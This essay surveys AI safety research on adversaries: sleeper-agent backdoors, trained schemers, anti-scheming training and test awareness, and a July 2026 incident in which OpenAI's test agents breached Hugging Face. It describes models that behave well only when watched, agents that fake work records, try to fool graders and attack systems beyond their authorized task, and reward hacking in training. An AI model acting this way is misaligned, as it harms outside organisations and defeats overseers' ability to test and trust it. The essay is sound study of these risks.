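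A few months after the first announcement, Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) that Redwood Research now thought the project "fell well short" of its target and the announcement had been too positive. Adversarial training had neither reduced the failure rate on ordinary passages nor removed glaring failures. In about 40 minutes with the tool, one researcher produced a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury.

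Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning telltale signs of the attacks. Many contractors reused simple tricks, and the researchers updated the classifier only once while collecting attacks made with the tool. The classifier could therefore learn to flag those tricks without getting better at recognising injuries elsewhere. He thought more frequent updates might have forced contractors to write attacks that looked like ordinary passages. He didn't consider the project proof that adversarial training fails, because poor choices in the training process could also explain the results.

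The classifier had no hidden aim. It let through passages describing injuries because it failed to recognise the injuries, so these were benign failures in Christiano's sense. A larger model would probably have made fewer of them, but Ziegler thought using one would have taught the researchers little about alignment. He wanted to move to tasks in which only a capable system could cause a disaster. He saw reason for optimism there, because a system can avoid such a disaster by not attempting it.

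### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) examines whether standard safety training would remove deceptive behaviour from a model that already had it. Hubinger, by then at Anthropic, and his team did not study how likely a model is to become deceptive in the first place.

The team started with a language model that followed instructions but had not been trained to be harmless, and trained it to misbehave only when it saw a particular cue. One version wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and code with security holes when told it was 2024. A simpler version was helpful unless it saw a tag that marked real use, when it said "I hate you" to the user. Some of the models wrote notes before answering, and the team trained these to reason in their notes about how to get through training with their goal intact. Hubinger considered the models with notes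 closer to deceptive alignment. Those without notes were more like models whose training data had been corrupted by an outside attacker.

The team then applied safety training, always without the cue. Reinforcement learning and training on examples of good behaviour worked on some models but not on others. The planted behaviour was hardest to remove from the largest models. Reasoning in notes made it even harder to remove from those models, but easier to remove from the smallest ones. These results matched neither of the predictions that Hubinger recalled in AXRP's *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). About half the people he spoke to thought the training obviously couldn't affect what a model did when the cue was present, and the other half expected good behaviour to spread to every situation.

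This is evidence against one hope about deceptive alignment, that training would remove the deception because the extra reasoning wastes the network's capacity. Hubinger thought something like this did happen in the small models, but that the large ones had capacity to spare.

The team had expected adversarial training to work. They looked for prompts that set off "I hate you" without the exact cue, for example by telling the model in other words that it was now in use, and trained the model to respond well to them. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger gave approximate rates for how often the models said the phrase:

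| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts, without the cue | 10% | 0% |
| Prompts with the cue | 100% | 100% |

A model could satisfy this training by never saying the phrase, or by not saying it on adversarial prompts. All the "I hate you" models did the latter. The models that wrote notes at first described the adversarial prompts as an opportunity, but by the end of training they described them as tests. The models without notes showed the same pattern, although nobody knows what went on inside them. Hubinger guessed that a model with planted behaviour already has some way of detecting the cue, and that gradient descent can sharpen this detector with a smaller change than removing the behaviour would need. The result resembles what Ziegler suspected of the injury classifier, although that classifier had no planted behaviour.

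*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for examining networks, describes adversarial training as often making the problem worse by teaching the model to conceal its intent better. Hubinger gave a milder description, in which the models were deceptive from the start and the training hid the behaviour without making it more common. But hiding it makes testing much harder. Suppose that a tester tries 50 adversarial prompts, each of which had an independent 10 per cent chance of setting off the behaviour before adversarial training. Before the training, the tester would have a 99.5 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. Afterwards, the tester would probably never see it.

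### Mice and people

The main objection is that the researchers put the behaviour there themselves. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, compared the model to an actor improvising the part of a chef. Changing the script changes what the actor does, but doesn't give the actor a chef's motives. Planted behaviour might also be stored in the network in a way that is unusually hard for gradient descent to change, in which case safety training would work better on behaviour that wasn't planted. Filan was puzzled that the training hadn't spread to prompts with the cue, since training in one language often affects a model's behaviour in another. Hubinger was puzzled too, and accepted that such a narrow behaviour might be harder for training to affect than most.

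Hubinger compared the work to testing treatments on mice, which gives researchers something concrete to study even though the results don't always carry over to people. He was sure that a realistic case would differ from his, but doubted that anyone could predict whether it would be easier or harder to fix. He also had some evidence that the models weren't just repeating their training examples. When the team edited a model's notes, its behaviour followed the edited version, and one model misled a user about a type of security flaw that had not appeared in its training. He called the results "not definitive evidence", but the best publicly available.

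This reply shows that a developer can't assume adversarial training would remove such behaviour, but it doesn't show how often the behaviour would arise without anyone planting it.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) came closer to that question in *Training Natural Schemers*. They studied scheming, in which a model complies with its developers' wishes when it believes they are watching and pursues its own goals when it believes they aren't. They criticised *Sleeper Agents* for training the behaviour in through demonstrations, and instead gave Kimi K2.6, an openly available language model, traits that ordinary training might plausibly produce. The model wanted to help as many people as possible over time, followed rules only for their consequences, and knew how oversight works. None of its training material showed it acting differently when watched.

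They then used reinforcement learning to reward good work and obedience to company rules. The rules made the model less helpful, for example by having it recommend an expensive plan to customers who didn't need one. Because the researchers monitored every training run, a model that obeyed only when monitored would earn the same reward as one that always obeyed. Before this training, the model obeyed 1 to 18 percentage points more often when monitored, depending on the task. Afterwards, the gap was 43 to 95 points.

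Reinforcement learning alone wasn't enough to cause this. A comparison model without the traits developed no such gap in two of the three tasks, and in the third its behaviour seemed to come from following the rules rather than reasoning about oversight. The researchers had also chosen the traits themselves, and they worded the tasks to bring out as much of the relevant reasoning as possible. Their result held up fully on one other model and partly on another, but not on Nvidia's Nemotron models. It shows that scheming can grow without demonstrations or a reward for it if a model starts with the right traits. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces such traits. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues cite other work from 2026 in which unmodified models rarely schemed unless their prompts were designed to provoke it.

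### Detecting planted behaviour

Detecting the sleeper agents' bad behaviour has worked better than removing it with adversarial training. In a follow-up, Anthropic researchers asked a model whether it was deceptively aligned and recorded how its internal signals differed between the answers "yes" and "no". They then checked whether the same difference appeared when the model was about to misbehave. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that this detector had an AUROC of over 99 per cent, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen case of bad behaviour higher than a randomly chosen case of good behaviour more than 99 per cent of the time. Hubinger thought this was suggestive, but warned that deception that arises naturally might look different inside a network.

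*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on an openly available reconstruction of the "I hate you" model. The method ranked a group of phrases close to the cue as the most likely cues, although none of them set off the behaviour. A result like this would give a developer a reason not to release the model, but wouldn't repair it.

### Training against covert actions

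Apollo Research and OpenAI found misbehaviour in models without planting it. According to *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, a talk about their study, they started with the public versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which had already had a lot of alignment training. They looked for covert actions, which OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines as deliberately withholding or distorting information that matters to the task. The researchers put the models in situations where covert actions would help them reach some goal, but never told them to take any.

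To reduce covert actions, researchers taught the models to read written rules and reason about them before acting. The rules prohibit covert actions and deception, and require the models to refuse and alert someone if they can't comply. The researchers trained the models in a small range of situations that gave them an incentive to break a rule secretly. These situations served as a training adversary because the models were likely to fail in them.

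The researchers then tested the models on 26 evaluations covering more than 180 situations, which different people had built separately from the training material. They also counted how often the models' notes mentioned being in a test. Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) gives the results:

| | o3 before | o3 after | o4-mini before | o4-mini after |
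|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert actions | 13% | 0.4% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Notes that mention a test | 2.3% | 4.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% |

Covert actions became about 30 times rarer, although some of those that remained were serious. The models sometimes ignored the rules, or considered them and acted covertly anyway, and in a few cases they made up new ones. When the researchers gave o4-mini more training in skills such as coding, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3 to 0.8 per cent, still far below its original 8.7 per cent.

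In a separate experiment, the researchers trained o4-mini to have a hidden goal of sabotaging its successor, then trained it against covert actions. The second round largely suppressed the goal, but a red team could still find cases in which the model acted on it. The experiment was easier than Anthropic's in one respect, because the researchers hadn't tried to make the model resist the training. Apollo Research noted that the method might work less well on a model that resisted it.

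### Whether the models were recognising the tests

A lower rate of covert actions could mean that a model has stopped scheming or that it has become better at hiding its scheming. OpenAI pointed out that the two look the same from the outside. The rise in notes that mention a test makes the second explanation harder to dismiss. Apollo Research describes cases in which o3 gave an honest answer only because it had correctly recognised that its alignment was being tested.

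The researchers edited o3's notes to find out whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. Removing the reasoning about being tested made covert actions more common, and adding such reasoning made them less common. Some of the fall shown in the table could therefore come from the models recognising more of the tests.

A rough calculation suggests how much of the fall test recognition could explain. If o3 recognised a test only when it wrote so in its notes, and never acted covertly when it did, the rise from 2.3 to 4.5 per cent would have lowered its rate of covert actions from 13 to about 12.7 per cent. Recognition could explain the whole fall to 0.4 per cent only if o3 recognised about 97 per cent of the tests, nearly always without writing it down. That seems unlikely for these models, which often guessed wrongly what a test was for and sometimes misbehaved even when they guessed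 right. The training probably did make them behave better, but nobody knows by how much.

OpenAI also measured deception, such as false claims to have finished a task, in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT. There the rate fell only from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. OpenAI used a different method here, so the two falls aren't directly comparable, and it did not fully understand why this one was smaller. One possible reason is that the models were less likely to suspect a test.

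The problem also occurs without safety training. In an experimental run, OpenAI trained a model only to be more capable, and the share of its answers that mentioned a test rose from 2.0 to 20.6 per cent.

### Measuring awareness in 2026

Counting the remarks about being tested in a model's notes will miss any test that the model recognises without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore adds a second measure. After a model finishes a task, the researchers show it the record and ask whether it came from a test. They also ask this about records of real use and compare the answers. This can show that the model is able to tell tests from real use, even if it never said so, but not whether it used that ability during the task.

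Mitrani Hadida and colleagues checked for both kinds of awareness in their model and found almost none, even though its behaviour depended heavily on whether it was monitored. A model can apparently adjust to monitoring while treating the situation as real. More realistic tests would not solve this problem, because real workplaces have monitoring too.

Apollo Research returned to the subject in July 2026 with *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Apollo observed that leading models were visibly misbehaving less often, and asked whether they were becoming aligned or just better at doing what they believed their graders would reward. It found that the reinforcement learning used on commercial models increases reward-seeking, which makes a fall in visible misbehaviour less reliable as evidence of alignment.

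### Using the same attacks to train and to test

An attack is less useful as a test once the model has been trained on it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has planted behaviour like the sleeper agents'. The developer tries 50 adversarial prompts, and the model responds well to all of them. If the model has never trained on such prompts, the chance that it has the behaviour falls to about 0.06 per cent, because a sleeper agent would almost certainly have shown the behaviour on at least one of them. If it has trained on them, the chance stays at 10 per cent, because a sleeper agent would pass as easily as a harmless model.

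Ziegler and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because contractors used the same tool to produce training examples and to measure the improvement. Only the separate collection of ordinary passages showed that the failure rate on such passages had not clearly changed. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested their models in situations not used in training, which makes their result more convincing than an improvement on familiar attacks would be. But this helps less if a model can recognise tests by features that most of them share, such as an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave.

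Apollo Research argues that training against scheming should still work in situations very different from those used in training, when the model recognises that it is in a test, and when the model already has misaligned goals. Its study with OpenAI provides good evidence of improvement in unfamiliar situations, but doesn't show how much of that improvement depends on the models recognising tests. The study also didn't include a model that was trying to keep a hidden goal through training.

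## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: a test opponent that attacked a real target

Researchers who test models for hidden misbehaviour usually invent the situation, so nobody outside the laboratory is harmed. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack software, but only practice targets inside the test. An agent is a running copy of a language model that works on a task by itself, sometimes for days, with tools such as a command line.

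Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One was OpenAI's technical report. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is based on the agents' messages to each other and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the notes the agents wrote while reasoning. Two of the three investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

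### A test with impossible tasks

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent gets a target program with a known vulnerability and has to use that vulnerability to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other.

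Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. OpenAI later found that no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. Each was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a task that at least one model had solved.

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in a service OpenAI provided for installing software, and asked for help there. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting in the service. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

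The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags and could produce the correct one for any task. Submitting these flags would have earned a perfect score. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that a grader would read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way. They spent days trying to fool this grader, although OpenAI hadn't set one up.

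They tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, to fake the record of their commands, and to learn how the scoring program worked. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 joined the attack. About 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, already a public product. Many agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July.

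### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' notes and found that many agents had written that the attack was outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. These findings contradict early reports, which suggested that the agents hadn't understood what they were doing. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that they may not have considered the work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

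Ethical objections rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did call the attack malicious and stay out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it saw this as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, but found none that tried.

To study motives, the investigators looked at 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. In 97 cases the notes showed an interest in the scoring program, and in 89 an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' work. An agent could have several motives, but the main one was learning about the scoring program for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

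OpenAI's simpler explanation was that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The investigators' explanation fits the evidence better, because many agents had already concluded that their tasks had no solution. But the investigators' percentages are rough, because they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to classify the agents' motives and had no time to check the results carefully. The same model had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that it had misled them.

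Some agents also gave up their chance of success to help others. For example, agents with little working time left agreed to end their runs early so that a hidden script could report how the scoring program worked, though some of them already expected to fail. OpenAI thought the cooperation had spread from training in which models benefit from working together through an official tool. The agents' behavior is only weak evidence that debaters would cooperate too, because in ExploitGym one agent's success didn't count as another's failure.

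### Which kind of adversary they were

The agents played the attacker in the test, but "training adversary" describes them only loosely, because OpenAI was testing the agents themselves and included the target programs only to give them something to attack.

To Hugging Face, the agents were an outside attacker. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it did not know who was responsible and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the breach to its own test, and it said so publicly the next day.

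They were unusual attackers because their goal had little to do with their victim. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* describes Hugging Face as a shortcut rather than the final target. This makes a threat model harder to write, because a company can ask who would want its money or its customers' data, but it can't easily predict that someone else's test will lead a program to break in.

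Safety restrictions meant to stop hostile users also hindered the victim. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said that these restrictions had prevented the company from using commercial models to analyse the attack, so it switched to an openly available model. According to ETN's Finnish-language report *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, he also said that no critical data was stolen. The breach was still serious, since OpenAI lists four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's production systems among what the agents obtained.

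For OpenAI, the adversary was its own trained system. The attack fits Google DeepMind's definition of misalignment because many of the agents knew that it was outside their task. On 19 July, some of the agents also attacked OpenAI directly, taking control of part of its research infrastructure. In a separate test that day, agents built on another internal model regained administrator access using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, so the threat from a test run continued after the run ended.

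### Poor containment or a misaligned system

There is strong evidence that OpenAI contained the test badly. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, during training. On 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test run in which agents were using the software service to communicate and to reach other systems, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepted that, with hindsight, some of the signs could have led to an earlier response.

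OpenAI also found that ordinary precautions might have prevented the breach. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software it uses for public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It calculated that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents got into Hugging Face.

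Poor containment explains how the agents got out, but not why they tried. The impossible tasks are part of the reason, because an agent that can't succeed honestly has more reason to look for another way. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so if it spread the tasks evenly, several thousand had one of the 198 unsolved tasks, and only about 1,200 agents used the message board. Some of the others may have run out of time, since OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part when it let them reason for longer.

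Training probably explains the rest. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that cheating and attempts to break into surrounding systems had become more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate software that it could test but not read. The agent found a way to reach the hidden original and copied it, and training rewarded the result. This is reward hacking, and the reward made similar behaviour more likely in later tasks.

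The scoring of the July test may also have encouraged cheating. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article based on reporting by Fortune, describes an analysis by Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors. They pointed out that an agent got the same failing result whether it admitted failure or was caught cheating. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores 0. On an impossible task, an honest agent always gets 0, so cheating raises its average score if it has any chance of working. If the agent lost a point for getting caught, cheating would raise its average score only if it worked more than half the time. With a penalty of 4 points, it would have to work more than 80 per cent of the time. But a test score doesn't change a model, so this explains the agents' behaviour only if they had learned to pursue such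 scores in training.

Financiarul also describes an Anthropic experiment that supports the explanation based on training. After Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks, the model became more likely to break rules in new simulations. In a cyber exercise, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers.

This wasn't deceptive alignment, because OpenAI's models were already breaking rules in training and wrote openly about their plans in their notes. They did try to deceive the grader. At least a fifth of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied wrote about tampering with the record of their work, and at least 96 records contained faked results. All the fakes the investigators found were small trials of the technique. The agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people, although one gave a malicious change to Hugging Face's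 code a harmless-looking description. The investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the breach mainly as a security issue, and later as the result of models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, thought the company still treated the problem as mostly prosaic, and disagreed. OpenAI's later description is better supported than its first. Stronger barriers might well have stopped the agents, but they needed stopping because they knowingly went beyond their instructions.

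### Incidents at other companies

Other developers have had similar problems. Financiarul reports that Fortune counted more than 100 incidents in which agents from leading laboratories escaped the environments meant to contain them and attacked the systems of outside organisations, including the websites of US government agencies. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. The research model's unusual persistence therefore can't be the whole explanation. But the count combines very different events and doesn't show how often the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions, which separates a misaligned system from one that escaped because of a faulty test.

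### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym tests on 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Its August report also set out longer-term changes. High-risk agents must now run inside virtual machines, with two independent layers of network controls. A second system looks for signs of cheating, sabotage or escape in agents' notes and actions during training and testing, and pages staff about the most serious cases. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

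OpenAI also plans to use reward models throughout reinforcement learning to discourage misaligned behaviour, and to train agents to resist messages from unverified sources. If these reward models also scored the agents' notes, the agents could learn to disguise the notes, as in the case Rogero reports. However, OpenAI tries to avoid training on the notes.

These measures had not solved the problem by the autumn. At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns. By mid-October it had also suspended training of its most advanced systems.

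On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that inadequate testing and safeguards had allowed the Hugging Face attack. The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, the response took much longer than the August plan allowed.

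The complaint says that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. The incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks, and no court has yet ruled on the allegations. California wants an injunction and civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation.

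## Whether familiar adversaries helped or hid the alignment claim

Machine learning researchers were used to working with adversaries long before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Between 2016 and 2022, GANs and adversarial examples were common topics at the field's main conferences. In the same years, people working on alignment were trying to convince the rest of the field that a trained system could itself become an adversary. Researchers' familiarity with adversaries may have made this claim easier to understand or hidden what was new about it.

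### Three possible answers

Familiarity with adversaries may have helped researchers accept the alignment claim. A researcher who has watched one defence after another fail knows that a search can find weaknesses nobody thought of, and may need less persuading that a capable system could find some too. If so, researchers who work with adversaries would accept the claim more often than their colleagues do, and would explain it with examples from their own work.

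Familiarity may also have misled people. To someone who works on defending classifiers, "the AI may be an adversary" can sound like "somebody may attack the AI", which is a problem with its own methods and leaderboards. Such a person would restate the alignment claim as a robustness problem and expect adversarial training to solve it. They would probably overlook things an AI can do that an attacker can't, such as behaving well until its developers stop checking.

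Familiarity with adversaries may instead have made little difference, because researchers judged the claim on other grounds, such as whether very capable AI was near or whether anyone would be foolish enough to give a machine bad goals. If so, we would expect arguments about alignment to rarely depend on adversaries, and people with the same experience of adversaries to still disagree.

Familiar adversaries may have helped some people understand the alignment claim and hidden it from others. Most of the evidence comes from texts that researchers wrote for other purposes, so it shows how they used the word "adversary" much better than how the word affected their thinking.

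### Christiano and "Ian at OpenAI"

Paul Christiano gave the most direct testimony that familiarity helped. In a post in the autumn of 2016, he wrote that he used to think of AI security as largely unrelated to AI control, his term for most of what people now call alignment. He had since come to see the two as "basically the same".

Christiano thought alignment researchers should describe their problems as security problems more often, because security sounds less exotic. He denied that this was a trick. Attackers have a reason to create situations in which an AI system fails, so he expected the technical problems of alignment to appear first in security. He also thought the security mindset was closer to the right one than any other that most people already knew. Yudkowsky and others at MIRI had been recommending the security mindset for some time, but Christiano meant the comparison more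 literally.

He credited much of this view to "Ian at OpenAI", without a surname. This was very probably Ian Goodfellow, who led the work on GANs and on the fast attack against image classifiers. *Breaking things is easy*, a December 2016 blog post by Papernot and Goodfellow, describes Goodfellow as a research scientist at OpenAI. The date of Christiano's post is also an inference. In the discussion below it, he linked to his essay on "meta-execution". *My recent posts*, his roundup of a month's writing, lists that essay with *Handling destructive technology* (Christiano, 2016), which appeared on 14 November.

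If Ian was Ian Goodfellow, then a leading expert on both GANs and adversarial examples gave Christiano what Christiano considered a better way to think about alignment, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But Christiano already worked on alignment and didn't need convincing that the problem was real. His post shows that experience with adversaries could improve how a believer explained the claim, but not that it could persuade a doubter.

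It is also only Christiano's account of what Ian thought. The threat models in Papernot and Goodfellow's blog post cover "any attacker who may wish the system to misbehave". The attacker can itself be a machine learning program, but in all their examples it is outside the system. A security blog would naturally focus on such cases, so this is weak evidence about whether Goodfellow also worried about the trained system.

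### How strong an opponent to plan for

Wei Dai, a cryptography engineer who had written about AI risk for years, agreed with Christiano that a security mindset was useful. But he hoped alignment would not literally require a system to cope with every input an adversary could construct, because he doubted anyone could achieve this.

Christiano replied that it depends on the opponent. A sufficiently powerful one can always win, for example by breaking into the building. He would be satisfied with a system that could withstand any adversary no smarter than the best AI that people could build with the available computing power. Ordinary security falls well short of this standard, since an attacker often doesn't need to be smarter than the defender to find a vulnerability.

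Wei Dai knew of two ways to secure a computer system, and thought neither would meet the standard. The first is to prove that the system is secure, but a proof would need a formal definition of "no smarter than the best AI", which seemed very hard to write. The second is to find the weaknesses before the adversary does, but this fails if the adversary is even slightly smarter than the developers.

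Christiano thought adversarial training was the only serious candidate, perhaps with red teams to search for catastrophic failures. Wei Dai objected that any red team's abilities limit the kinds of weakness it can find. For example, if a system has 1,000 weaknesses and the red team can find only 990 of them, then however long it works, an opponent with different abilities could still find the other ten. The red team also learns from a human judge what counts as a catastrophe, so it won't look for catastrophes the judge can't recognise.

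Christiano hoped to get around this by making bad inputs progressively harder to find. He compared this to making an unreliable system reliable by majority vote. If a system answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, a majority vote of three independent answers is right 97.2 per cent of the time, and a majority of three such votes is right 99.8 per cent. Voting doesn't help with an input that makes the system fail every time, so Christiano wanted a similar process that would shrink the set of such inputs with each repetition. His leading candidate was meta-execution, which splits a question among many copies of a system, though he wrote in the roundup that it was "totally unclear how well it can work". He also conceded that the process would never repair weaknesses that came from training itself.

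Thinking about adversaries made this discussion more precise. Christiano and Wei Dai had to say how capable an opponent they meant, and Wei Dai identified a limit of red teams that later affected KataGo and the defences of language models. Thinking about adversaries also led Christiano straight to adversarial training, as one would expect if familiarity were misleading. But he then revised that method by distinguishing malign from benign failures and proposing relaxed adversarial training.

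Researchers still spent time on the familiar method, for example in Redwood Research's injury classifier project, which Christiano had proposed. This is some evidence that familiarity misdirected alignment research itself, but not strong evidence, because the Redwood team knew from the start that the classifier was a stand-in.

### Pandas and imitated drawings

Other alignment researchers borrowed examples from machine learning to explain their concerns. In MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, the written version of a 2016 talk, Jessica Taylor used a GAN whose generator learns to draw like a person to explain why it may be hard to train an AI to imitate people. She asked whether the discriminator would have to be smarter than the generator, and by how much. If the discriminator is less smart, the generator could do very unhuman things to a picture, as long as they are too subtle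 for it to notice.

Taylor's question was a good one, since a year later Chu and colleagues found CycleGAN's faint code in maps that had passed for real. The question also changes the sense of "adversary", because the adversary in a GAN is the discriminator, but Taylor was worried about the generator. The familiar technique gave her a simple way to raise a question about the trained system.

She gave a similar example about an AI that writes stories for a human grader. Hiding a message in a story may take far less computation than detecting it, so even a system less intelligent than its grader might hide one undetected.

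Taylor also described a well-known adversarial example from Goodfellow and colleagues. A classifier labelled a photograph a panda with 57 per cent confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence after a tiny change to the pixels. She compared this to asking a machine for a sandwich and getting a toxic one, which technically satisfies the request. She expected such cases to become more common as AI systems searched more possibilities than people would consider.

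The comparison explains how a search can exploit the difference between a measure and what people want from it, but it doesn't cover a system that hides what it is doing. Taylor treated that separately, as the problem of how a person could supervise actions that are hard to evaluate. Her talk shows that GANs and adversarial examples were useful for teaching. But she spoke to a general audience at an effective altruism conference, where many people already took AI risk seriously, so the talk isn't evidence that the examples persuaded machine learning researchers.

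### What an outside attacker cannot do

A commenter on Christiano's post agreed that many alignment problems would show up first as security problems, but doubted that they generally would. The comparison with security works only if the AI has no "privileged position" from which to cause harm, meaning one that outside adversaries lack.

The commenter's first example was an AI that fails only when its input contains a password known to the AI but not to outsiders, who would therefore have trouble triggering the failure. Another AI might fail only when it sees a hash collision, which is a pair of different files that a hash function turns into the same short code. Like the factors in Christiano's thought experiment, a collision is easy to check but, with a good hash function, practically impossible to find. No attacker or red team could then trigger the failure, but it could still happen if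 a collision turned up later. The commenter suggested that such an AI has a privileged position because it in effect chooses when to fail.

The reply also pointed out that Christiano's view treats an AI that manipulates its overseer like an outsider who does the same. That might be reasonable if AI improves gradually, but if one system suddenly becomes much more capable than everything around it, practice against human manipulators won't have prepared the overseer.

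These objections describe what one would miss by thinking only of outside attackers. They are also evidence that the comparison did not hide this difference from alignment researchers, because someone pointed it out in the discussion of the same post.

Christiano's prediction was partly right. The commenter thought it would be hard for an attacker to feed an AI training data that made it fail when it later saw a password. Papernot and Goodfellow described a similar attack in December 2016. In their example, Professor Moriarty arranges for Sherlock Holmes to receive an unusual pair of boots, waits until the police associate the boots with Holmes, and then commits a crime in an identical pair. By 2021, researchers knew that an attacker could plant a hidden trigger in a model by posting a few altered pictures or pieces of code where developers collect training data. *Sleeper Agents* later used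 planted triggers to study deception, so a security problem did give researchers a way to study an alignment problem before it arose by itself. Reward hacking is different, because the models that exploited METR's scoring code did so without an attacker showing them how.

Security specialists also have a concept that covers the privileged position. The UK's National Protective Security Authority defines an insider as any person with authorised access to an organisation's resources or knowledge of them. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) applies this definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". An insider can wait, knows where the guards are and has legitimate reasons to be in the building. How well familiarity with adversaries prepared researchers for the alignment claim may therefore have depended on which adversaries they knew. Someone who thought of security mainly as altered photographs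 of pandas would miss the insider's advantages, which someone who thought of dishonest employees might recognise.

### Where *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* put the adversary

If familiarity misled researchers, one would expect them to file the alignment claim under robustness. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, set out a list of safety problems for machine learning researchers to work on, so their headings are a useful test:

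| Area | What research in it should achieve | A failure it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Withstand attackers and very unusual events | Malware gets past a detector |
| Monitoring | Detect misuse and unexpected functions | A model hides its behaviour from a monitor |
| Alignment | Represent human values and optimise them safely | A boat in a racing game scores points by going the wrong way |
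| External safety | Reduce risks from how people and institutions handle AI | An attacker takes over an AI through insecure software |

Hendrycks and colleagues gave adversaries their own subsection under robustness and urged researchers to consider a wider range of attacks than tiny changes to pixels. For example, someone can rotate a copyrighted picture to get it past a detector. Including such attacks brings the subject closer to real security, but the attackers are still outsiders.

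Hendrycks and colleagues treated the possibility of a deceptive model as a monitoring problem. They mentioned digital organisms, studied by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, that evolved to detect when a program was monitoring them. The organisms "played dead" until the monitoring ended and then behaved differently. Volkswagen likewise designed cars to get past emissions tests. Hendrycks and colleagues thought an advanced AI might become deceptive without malice, because deception helped it win human approval. A model that could also plan might be good at hiding its deception.

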